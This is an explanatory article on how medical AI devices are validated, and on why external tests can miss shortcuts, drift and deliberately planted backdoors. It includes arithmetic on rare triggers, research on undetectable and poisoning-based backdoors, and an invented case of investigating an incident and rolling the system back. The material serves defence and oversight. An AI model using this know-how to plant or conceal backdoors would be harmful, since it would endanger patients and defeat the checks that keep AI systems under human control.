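A test on outside data and separate computers can expose a fault only if the fault changes enough results for someone to notice. Pharma News Intelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities* describes a study of 130 medical AI devices approved in the US from 2015 to 2020, 93 of which had no publicly reported assessment at more than one site. In a case study, the researchers found that models for detecting a collapsed lung did well on patients from one hospital and much worse on patients from two others. They concluded that testing at a single site "can mask weaknesses in the models".

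The argument for outside validation as a check on hidden vulnerabilities has four premises:

1. Developers usually test a model on cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data, so some faults don't lower the test score.
2. Cases from other hospitals make those faults produce errors.
3. The errors are numerous enough for an evaluator to notice.
4. The model that the evaluator tests behaves like the one that hospitals use.

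If all four premises are true, a bad result exposes a hidden fault and a good result shows that the model has no serious one. Strong evidence supports the premise that developers' own tests can hide faults. The other premises are true of only some faults, so a good result proves much less than a bad one.

### Hospital cues in pneumonia detection

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on other patients from those two places and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

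The model had probably learned to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, predicted pneumonia quite well (AUC 0.861). A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either place. One cue was the metal marker that staff place in the corner of an image to show left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

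To test this explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with half from each hospital. The sets differed only in how common pneumonia was among each hospital's patients.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
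| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about equally well in internal and external tests. The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model looked in the internal test and the worse it did in Indiana.

A developer could also have discovered the inflated score without outside data, by testing the model separately at each hospital. When the researchers did this, the original model's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it. The Indiana result of 0.815 was therefore no worse than the model's performance within either hospital. The Indiana data also included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

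Zech and colleagues also found a data fault that none of these scores revealed. They noticed it only when they looked through the images themselves. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards did, and the archive stored the emergency images as negatives, with air in white. A network could tell portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy. Because pneumonia was more common on the wards, a model could have used the inverted colours as a clue to the diagnosis.

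### The Epic sepsis model

Zech and colleagues built their model for the study, but the sepsis model from Epic Systems was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when outside researchers tested it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model regularly updates each patient's risk score so that staff can start treatment early.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.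 The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which only 12% of the model's alerts were correct.

Epic disputed the Michigan study, and part of the gap in AUC came from a disagreement about which patients had sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, too imprecise. The fall in AUC therefore reflects both new patients and a new definition. Evaluating the model on the Michigan patients under both definitions would have separated the two effects.

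Results from later tests varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. The meta-analysis combined three studies with cohorts totalling 922,754 and found a pooled AUC of 0.65, but almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital that had read only the most favourable study would have thought the model performed well.

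Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, had moved to the second.

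The 2026 study tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, then switched its alerts to the new version and kept running the old one silently for comparison. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Georgia | MetroHealth, Ohio |
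|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that detects 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A threshold that works well at one hospital can work poorly at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. An investigator therefore can't conclude that tampering occurred just because two hospitals have different thresholds.

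Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, that removed 30% of the sepsis cases (last row of the table). If those cases count as missed, the model detected about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.6 × 0.7), not 60%.

These studies found shortcuts, disputed definitions and poor performance that arose without an attacker. Nobody has confirmed an attack on a clinical AI system, so outside validation is not known to have uncovered one.

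### How few studies use outside data

Most published models have probably never been externally validated. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for articles on machine learning published from 2010 to 2023. Of 6,459 articles, 239 (3.7%) mentioned external validation. The share ranged from 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems* to 21.8% in *Lancet Digital Health*, and 232 of the 239 articles came from the last five years of the period.

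The researchers present 4% as the share of studies that validated their systems on data from other settings, but they did not read all the papers to check. They counted articles with terms such as "external validation" or "external dataset" in the title, abstract or keywords. This search would miss a study that mentioned its outside test only in the main text, and it would count one that only recommended such tests. It also didn't exclude reviews and editorials, which have no model to validate. The true share could be well above 4%, but it would have to be many times higher for outside validation to be normal practice.

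Marconi and Cabitza define external validation as a test on naturally varied data, rather than data altered artificially or maliciously. By that definition, a model can pass external validation without anyone checking how it responds to an attack.

### Faults too rare to notice

A backdoor can reveal itself in a validation study only if the trigger appears in the test cases. If a share p of patients have the trigger and the test contains n patients, the chance that it appears at least once is:

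1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the trigger is a type of implant that 1 in 10,000 patients have. In a test with 5,000 patients, the chance that at least one has the implant is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 39%.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that it appears in 5,000 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 patients | 99% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 patients | 39% | About 30,000 |
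| 1 in 100,000 patients | 5% | About 300,000 |
| Never, because the attacker adds it | 0% | No number is enough |

These figures are too optimistic for a backdoor that hides disease. If the trigger makes the model miss pneumonia, it has no visible effect on patients without pneumonia. With pneumonia in 5% of X-rays, only 1 patient in 200,000 would have both the implant and the disease, and the chance of finding such a patient among 5,000 is about 2.5%. Even if the sample included one, the evaluator would see only one more miss than the roughly 25 expected from a model with 90% sensitivity.

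An artificial trigger, such as a small pattern that the attacker draws on an image, doesn't occur in genuine X-rays. The evaluator could collect genuine cases from every hospital in the country and never see it. It appears only in images the attacker has altered, and those would be in the records of the hospital under attack.

Outside tests also miss a trigger that occurs naturally at only one hospital. If a model ignores pneumonia whenever a certain portable scanner prints its mark in the corner of the image, and other hospitals don't own that scanner, the model will do better in their tests than at the original hospital. The outside results could then give false reassurance about a fault that the original hospital's own cases would reveal.

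The fault may also affect a group of patients who do appear in the test. Suppose the model normally detects 90% of pneumonias, but only 60% in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the patients with the disease. The overall sensitivity is then:

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 60% = 89.4%

In a test with 500 diseased patients, the expected number of misses rises from 50 to 53. That number varies by chance with a standard deviation of nearly 7, so three more misses would not stand out. An evaluator would need about 16,000 diseased patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall in overall sensitivity with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, that means collecting more than 300,000 X-rays.

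Checking the subgroup by itself works far better. Ten of the 500 patients belong to it, and the model should miss about one of them normally and about four with the fault. If the evaluator raises an alarm at four or more misses, the chance of detecting the fault is 62% and the chance of a false alarm is 1.3%. But with 50 subgroups of that size, there is almost an even chance of at least one false alarm. Collecting extra cases from the subgroups that matter most is a good compromise. With 20 diseased patients in a subgroup and an alarm at five or more misses, the chance of detection rises to 95%, with a 4% chance of a false alarm.

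### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Testing on more cases helps reveal faults like these, but not every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a company that trains a model for a client could hide a backdoor that nobody without the company's secret key has a practical way to detect. With the key, the company can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

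To make this precise, let h be a model from honest training, h̃ a model with the backdoor, and T any test that runs in a feasible amount of time and returns 1 if it judges a model to have a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, this difference is too small to be of use:

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

A test that wrongly accuses 1% of honest models would then also accuse about 1% of the models with a backdoor.

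The researchers proved two versions of the result under different assumptions about the tester. In the black-box version, which applies to any model, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. If the digital signatures used are secure, the tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. Outside validation is a black-box test, so adding more hospitals would not help detect the alteration.

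In the "white-box" version, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The researchers proved this version of the result only for some simple kinds of model, including a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. Spectral signatures would fail against these backdoors too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger result for deep networks, that even unlimited computing power would not help the tester.

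The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that any medical product contains one. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training process. Someone who can only add mislabelled images to a hospital's archive has much less power. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko (*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*) proves that the trigger rule of a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned examples can't be kept secret in the same way. If the attacker's examples were enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with the model's weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. Experiments on four language models were consistent with the proof.

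However, the defender first needs examples that contain the trigger. Kaneko's result could help a hospital that has already discovered an attack identify other affected images, but it doesn't help the hospital discover the attack. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes the two problems.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that can't be found may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

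They illustrate the idea with a faulty program that adds two numbers, x and y, but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs. The user doesn't know which inputs are affected. Instead of asking for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for three sums:

1. x + u
2. y − u
3. the sum of those two results, which should equal x + y

The program works with numbers that wrap around after a maximum, like hours on a clock, so u can be completely random. Each of the three answers has a 15% risk of being wrong, so the risk that at least one is wrong is at most 45%, and all three are correct at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. With about 500 repetitions, that result is wrong at most about 1% of the time, even if x + y is one of the sums that the program always gets wrong.

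A similar method can work for a model with a backdoor. Software runs the model on random, ordinary-looking inputs and calculates the answer to the suspicious input from the results. The defender therefore never relies on the model's own answer to that input, which an attacker may have prepared. The defender also doesn't need access to the weights or have to trust whoever trained the model.

The method only works if the true answers follow a simple pattern, so that the answer for one patient can be calculated from the answers for others. The proofs cover cases where the truth is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as a shallow decision tree. A risk score based on a few blood results might qualify. Nobody knows a formula like this linking the pixels of an X-ray to pneumonia, so the method offers no protection for most imaging products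 today. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

Hospitals should not assume that fine-tuning a model on local patients will remove a backdoor, because the 2022 paper also showed that some backdoors can survive further training.

### Repeated local tests

Some researchers think one-time outside validation is the wrong goal. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that every hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. They suggest starting with past records, then running the model in silent mode and using the results to fine-tune it.

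Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will serve. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order. Youssef's team says that if a model predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

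The evidence supports testing a model repeatedly. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) in Chicago tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, with X-rays from a partly later period. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, because patients, treatments and measurements change. A test at another hospital could not have revealed the new LDH kit that shifted Clalit's results. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that outside validation on old records also can't show whether the data a model needs will be available when a clinician needs the prediction.

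The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because a hospital's first local test is itself an external validation if the developer has never used that hospital's data. Local testing is no longer external validation once the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own patients and then tests it on more of its patients.

The main objection to local testing is that the test data can contain the same fault as the training data. If Mount Sinai had fine-tuned a pneumonia model on its own X-rays, including the inverted ones, and then tested it on later X-rays from the same scanners, the model could have scored well by using the inverted colours as a clue. Zech and colleagues warn that training and testing a model for a single site does not necessarily solve the problem of hidden clues. An intruder with access to the archive could also alter both the fine-tuning and test cases.

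The model may also have changed the outcomes it is tested against. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still appear accurate. For example, suppose a model flags 100 intensive care patients as likely to die, and 40 of them would die with full treatment. Doctors trust the model and limit treatment, and 80 die. The hospital's next local test counts 80 correct predictions instead of 40, so the model seems to have improved.

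The opposite can happen when treatment prevents the predicted event, and the paper suggests that this could help explain low scores like the one from Michigan. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) describe the same difficulty in monitoring models after deployment in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that few developers allow for it.

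The 2026 test of Epic's second version may have had this problem. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. But sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

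Local tests should therefore supplement outside validation, not replace it. A local test can find a changed blood test kit or a scanner that prints an unusual mark, while an outside test can find a shortcut that works only at the hospitals that trained the model. An intruder who controls only the local archive also cannot alter results from another hospital.

Both kinds of test can miss faults that come from medical practice that is the same everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that has learned to recognise tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. To expose this fault, the evaluator has to deliberately test the model on collapsed lungs without a tube and on tubes in patients whose lungs have already re-expanded.

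## Investigating an alarm and acting on it

When a check raises an alarm, a hospital has to protect patients before it knows the cause, and investigate while the evidence still exists. The table gives a reasonable order of investigation, though it isn't an official standard. Copying the evidence comes early because a restart or an update can destroy it, and examining the training data comes last because it takes the most work.

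| Step | Favours drift | Favours an accident | Favours an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the signal | The errors build up over months or follow an outbreak | The errors start on the day of an update or repair | The errors start suddenly, with no known event that day |
| 2. Preserve evidence | The logs are complete and ordinary | The logs contain crashes or failed transfers | Log entries are missing or fail their hash check |
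| 3. Look for authorised changes upstream | Only the patients have changed | A recorded change matches the start date | Somebody made a change that nobody recorded or admits to |
| 4. Compare software and settings with the approved versions | Everything matches | The server has an old release or a factory setting | A file has no valid signature, or an account changed a setting without its owner's knowledge |
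| 5. Replay cases | The previous version of the model does just as badly | Scores differ only for images from one converter | An archived image differs from the scanner's copy in one small area |
| 6. Break results down by site and patient group | Errors are most common where the patients changed most | Errors follow one scanner, ward or form | Errors follow a mark or feature with no medical meaning |
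| 7. Examine the training data | The labels are right but the cases are old | Wrong labels come from a script or form that everyone used | Wrong labels come from one account, or the images share an added mark |

None of these findings is proof. An attacker could wait for a software update and make a change on the same day, so that the change looks like an accident. Drift or an accident is still the better first guess, but the team should handle the evidence as if the case might go to court.

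### An invented alarm and its cause

Suppose two hospitals in the same group use an AI product that moves chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia to the top of the radiologists' list. Radiologists still read every image. On 1 March, the hospitals install version 3, which the manufacturer has retrained on the hospitals' recent X-rays. Every month, software compares the AI's results with the diagnoses doctors record when patients go home. In mid-April, it reports that the AI missed 85 of 430 pneumonias in March, or about 20%, compared with the usual 10%.

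The team first confirms the signal. Two radiologists re-read the 85 X-rays and find pneumonia on 75. The other ten patients developed it after the X-ray. That leaves 75 misses among 420 pneumonias. A 10% miss rate would give 42, with a standard deviation of about 6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The misses also jumped in the first week of March, which makes slow drift less likely.

A sudden change can still be drift. Noori and colleagues found that the AUC of Mount Sinai's model for predicting missed appointments fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. More patients than usual stayed home on those days, and nothing was wrong with the software.

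The team then preserves the evidence. It copies the weights, settings, logs and March images to separate storage, hashes each copy and records who made it and when. It also stops the automatic deletion of old logs and copies the server's memory before anyone restarts the machine, because a restart would erase a change that exists only in memory. A hospital can preserve useful logs only if the product keeps them. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that manufacturers design devices to record events such as login attempts and configuration changes in security logs stored off the device. In this case the logs are complete.

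Next, the team looks for authorised changes. It asks every department that supplies data to the AI, because a cause can be as remote as Clalit's new blood test kit. It also asks the manufacturer, which may have changed a cloud service without telling its customers. For some products, the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan. This document describes which changes the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains, so it gives the team a list of changes to ask about. The team finds three:

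- the installation of version 3 on 1 March
- a security patch to the main hospital's image gateway on 5 March
- a new template for radiology reports in intensive care, introduced the previous November

The team sets the template aside because the AI reads images, not reports.

The hashes of the weights, code, label map and settings all match the signed list for version 3, so nobody seems to have altered the installed files. If the threshold had been wrong, the team would have used the log to find the account that changed it and asked its owner about the change. Most changes of this kind are probably maintenance that somebody forgot to record. If the owner had known nothing about it, the team would have needed to assume an intruder had used the account.

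Replaying cases also rules out the gateway. Scanners often keep images for only a few days, so the team copies this week's 1,500 X-rays from them and runs version 3 on the copies on a separate computer. The scores match those from the live system. The team then runs version 2 on the 420 pneumonias from March. It finds 35 of the 75 that version 3 missed and misses only two that version 3 found. That makes 42 misses, which matches the usual rate. Both versions processed the same patients' images, so drift would have affected both. The fault must therefore have entered during retraining.

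Breaking the results down shows who is affected.

| Patients | Pneumonias in March | Missed by version 3 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital, intensive care | 45 | 29 | 64% |
| Main hospital, all others | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Second hospital, intensive care | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Second hospital, all others | 110 | 11 | 10% |

The two hospitals have different scanners, so a local equipment fault is unlikely. The team splits the intensive care patients further and finds that version 3 missed 37 of the 40 pneumonias in patients with breathing tubes but only 2 of the 20 in patients without them. To rule out chance, the team checks the first two weeks of April, when version 3 missed 17 of 19 pneumonias in patients with tubes.

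The team examines the training data only at this point. The retraining set contains 1,200 X-rays of patients with breathing tubes, and 1,150 of them are labelled "normal". A radiologist reads a random 200 of those 1,150 and finds pneumonia on 70, which suggests that about 400 of the 1,150 labels are wrong. The reports for all 70 contain the phrase "No change since previous image", which comes from the November template. The hospitals' labelling software labels any report that names no disease "normal". So if a patient had pneumonia on Monday and still had it on Tuesday, Tuesday's X-ray went into the training set as normal. The model learned from these labels that a breathing tube means there is no pneumonia.

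Poisoning could also produce a few hundred wrong labels, so the team has to trace their origin to determine whether this was an attack. Fourteen radiologists wrote the reports, on all shifts, and the archive contains no later edits. Rerunning the labelling software on the original reports produces the same wrong labels. If the labels in the training set had differed from the software's output, somebody would have changed them afterwards, and the team would have had to treat the case as an attack.

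The test before installation missed the fault because the same software had labelled the test cases. Each time version 3 called one of these pneumonias normal, the test counted the answer as correct.

If the product had come from a manufacturer that trained it entirely elsewhere, the hospitals would have had to stop after the sixth step and send their findings to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could still have used the finding about breathing tubes to choose which few hundred images to read first.

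### When to withdraw the system

Withdrawing an AI system also has a downside, which depends on how the hospital uses it. Suppose radiologists in the invented case read flagged X-rays after about one hour and the rest after about ten. Without the AI, every X-ray would wait about nine hours. Even with its fault, version 3 correctly flags about 11 pneumonias a day and misses two or three. Switching it off would make those 11 patients wait about eight hours longer and the other two or three wait about one hour less. The hospitals can therefore reasonably leave version 3 running for the two or three days they need to prepare version 2, as long as the radiologists know that an X-ray without a flag may still show pneumonia.

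The decision would be different in at least three situations:

- **The hospital finds an unexplained change to the model or its settings.** Whoever made it could make a worse one tomorrow, so past error rates say little about future harm.
- **No clinician checks the result.** A missed patient might then never get a diagnosis.
- **A wrong result leads directly to a dangerous treatment.** An AI that suggests drug doses is an example.

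In these situations, the hospital should immediately stop showing the results and look for the cause afterwards. It can usually leave the software running in silent mode, which protects patients without destroying evidence. If an intruder may still have access, the hospital should disconnect the server from the network but leave the power on.

The FDA advises manufacturers to weigh benefit against risk before a device changes its normal operation in response to a security event. Losing a system can also be dangerous. In its guidance, the FDA mentions a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients.

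Sometimes a hospital can switch off only the alarms that cause trouble. Intensive care doctors in Bern told Noori and colleagues that alarms from their organ failure model often came just after admission. The records confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already watching the patient closely. The hospital stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour and kept the rest.

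Clinicians need a short message stating which results are unreliable, since when, and what to do instead. For the chest X-ray product, doctors would mark urgent requests themselves and radiologists would read all intensive care images first. For a sepsis model, nurses would go back to scheduled checks of temperature, pulse and blood pressure. The screen should read "AI result unavailable", because a blank space could look like a normal result. Staff who have used an AI product for years may be out of practice at working without it, so the hospital should rehearse a day without it, as hospitals already do for power cuts.

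The hospital also has to decide in advance who can switch the system off. If only a committee can authorize this and the alarm comes on a Saturday night, the AI may keep running until the committee meets on Tuesday.

### Rolling back

A rollback replaces the current version of a product with an earlier one that worked. The hospital should restore the weights, code, settings, label map and software libraries together, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new preprocessing code. It then checks the hashes, runs the known-answer cases and compares the scores on a few hundred recent images with scores from before the faulty update.

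Rolling back can reopen old security holes. Because an attacker could install an older version to exploit a flaw that the newer one had fixed, the FDA advises manufacturers not to allow rollbacks unless absolutely necessary for safety, and to log any that happen. For exceptional cases, it suggests that the manufacturer sign a special authorisation. It is often safer to put the old weights and their preprocessing code into the current, patched software and test the combination. The manufacturer has to prepare that package, so the hospital should ask for it in advance.

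Some faults remain after a rollback. If a converter damages the images, every version of the model will receive damaged images. If the training data were faulty for years, the previous version may have learned the same fault. In the invented case, the manufacturer trained version 2 before the November template existed, and the replay confirmed that it works. If an intruder has controlled the server, restoring the model on the same machine achieves little. The hospital has to rebuild the server from clean copies that predate the intrusion and change every password and key stored on it.

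The same guidance recommends that devices let an authorised user restore a trusted default configuration. That helps with a corrupted settings file, but the default threshold may differ from the one the hospital chose, so someone has to check it before the system is used again.

### Finding and re-reading affected cases

The hospital next has to find the patients who received wrong results. It starts with every case processed between the earliest possible date of the fault and the day the system was fixed or withdrawn. If nobody knows when the fault began, this period begins on the last day a check showed that the system worked. Weekly known-answer tests would limit the uncertainty to a week, and annual ones to a year.

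In the invented case, version 3 ran for 48 days and analysed 14,400 X-rays. Reading them all again at three minutes each would take 720 hours. The team can reduce this by using what it knows about the fault:

1. It lists the 960 X-rays of patients with breathing tubes and selects the 940 that version 3 did not flag.
2. It runs version 2 on the remaining 13,440 X-rays and selects the 60 that version 2 flags and version 3 did not.
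3. Radiologists re-read these 1,000 X-rays, which takes 50 hours. They start with patients who went home without treatment for pneumonia.

The radiologists should write down their own findings before they see the AI result or the first report. They find 57 pneumonias among the patients with breathing tubes. The first reports mentioned 55 of these, so those patients were diagnosed, though possibly late. The other two patients' doctors get a phone call the same day. If the fault may have changed a patient's care, the hospital should tell the patient.

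What the hospital has to check depends on the fault. If someone altered images in the archive, the hospital has to find the scanner's copies or repeat the scans, because re-reading the archived copies would repeat the mistake. If an image went into the wrong patient's file, the hospital has to check both that patient and the patient who was scanned.

Wrong results can also spread into other systems. The hospitals have to correct the 400 labels and find every other model and research dataset that has used the same labelling software since November. If an AI system had written false diagnoses into health records, as happened to the man in London, staff would have to remove them from each record and from any letters that repeated them.

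### What the log must contain

This search is possible only if the hospital kept a record of every result. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a format with one record for each time a model runs. The last column of the table shows how the investigators in the invented case would use each field.

| MedLog field | Contents | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record number, server and times | Finding all 14,400 X-rays from the 48 days |
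| Model instance | Model, version and any changes made while running | Separating results of version 2 from those of version 3 |
| User identity | The person or program that started the run | Looking for runs from an unexpected account |
| Target identity | The patient | Listing whom to contact |
| Inputs | The data, or a reference to a large file | Replaying the same images |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Intermediate steps and measures of uncertainty | Checking whether version 3 was unsure or confidently wrong |
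| Outputs | The score or text for clinicians | Selecting the X-rays without a flag |
| Outcomes | Later treatment and diagnosis | Counting missed pneumonias |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments | Finding earlier complaints from intensive care |

The logging software sends each record in pieces to a separate collector, through a write-only connection. The first message goes out when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then crashes. Later messages use the same record number to add the result and, perhaps weeks later, the outcome. A hospital can install the software at the gateway that passes data to the model, without changing the model.

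MedLog's core fields would not be enough to detect every kind of tampering. Each record should also include the settings in use and the hashes of the image and the signed component list. An intruder on the AI server can't use a write-only connection to change old records, but can still send false new ones.

Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could save storage by keeping full records during trials and after major updates, then keeping only a sample or the high-risk cases. A sample is enough to measure accuracy, but not to list every affected patient. MedLog also allows short records for all cases and detailed ones for a few, which is the better choice here. The 2.9 million records that Mount Sinai collected in about eight months would fill only about 6 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes each.

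The hospital should keep the short records for longer than a fault could go unnoticed. If poisoning can stay hidden for up to 24 months, as Abtahi and colleagues estimate, deleting logs after 90 days would be a mistake.

### Legal duties and official advice

US law sets a few duties for makers of medical AI, and regulators and industry bodies add much more advice. In FDA guidance, the word "should" indicates a recommendation. The FDA holds manufacturers responsible for monitoring their devices for risks, expects hospitals to protect their own networks, and holds both responsible for reducing risks to patients.

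The main binding rule on security is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It has applied since 29 March 2023 to manufacturers seeking permission to sell a "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets this broadly and counts a device with a USB port. Besides listing their software components, these manufacturers must:

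- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product is on sale
- have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure
- release updates on a regular cycle for known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable
- release updates as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks

These duties would not have helped much in the invented case, because a faulty labelling script is not a security vulnerability. The FDA's general quality rules, which took effect in revised form on 2 February 2026, are more relevant. They require manufacturers to manage risks, validate their software and handle complaints.

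Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) points out that a manufacturer may have to report a device correction or a possible adverse event to the FDA, and that changed software may need a new submission. US hospitals have reporting duties too. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, they must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and they must report serious injuries to the manufacturer.

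The rest is advice, with varying degrees of influence. The FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance contains the recommendations on logs, rollbacks and trusted settings. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that the February edition updated its references from the old quality rules to the new ones. The 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans is also final and not binding, but manufacturers that want to update their models often have a strong reason to follow it, because with an authorised plan they can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one.

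The FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices, which lists data poisoning as a threat, according to National Law Review, is still a draft. The agency gave it lower priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. On 1 October 2026, it moved the guidance to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, so a final version could appear within a year.

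Advice can affect manufacturers before it is final. The FDA has recognised CR515, a 2025 report on the security of machine learning devices from AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" since then in FDA questions about matters such as data poisoning. The law firm sells advice on these submissions, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is also well placed to notice such a change. A manufacturer that ignores CR515 breaks no law, but it may have to answer the FDA's questions on the same matters before it can sell its product.

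For products built on generative AI, the FDA has published only a discussion paper, with comments open until 19 October 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper sets no expectations yet. In it, the FDA suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general model as well as their own product. That would help when another company updates the model and the medical product's answers suddenly change.

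Hospitals get more direct help from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's voluntary guides. The council's April 2026 guide covers AI from outside suppliers. According to the council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), hospitals often don't know all the subcontractors and open-source components behind a product, which makes it harder to coordinate a response when a model fails. The guide promotes openness through contracts. A useful contract would require the supplier to report every change to the model, keep the previous version available and answer questions about training data within a fixed number of days. The June guide, announced in *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), helps hospitals set up internal oversight of data poisoning, model drift and attacks on AI.

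Article 15 of the AI Act will make some of this binding in the European Union. It requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to withstand attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act sets a later start date for AI in medical devices than for other high-risk AI, and that date had not arrived by October 2026.

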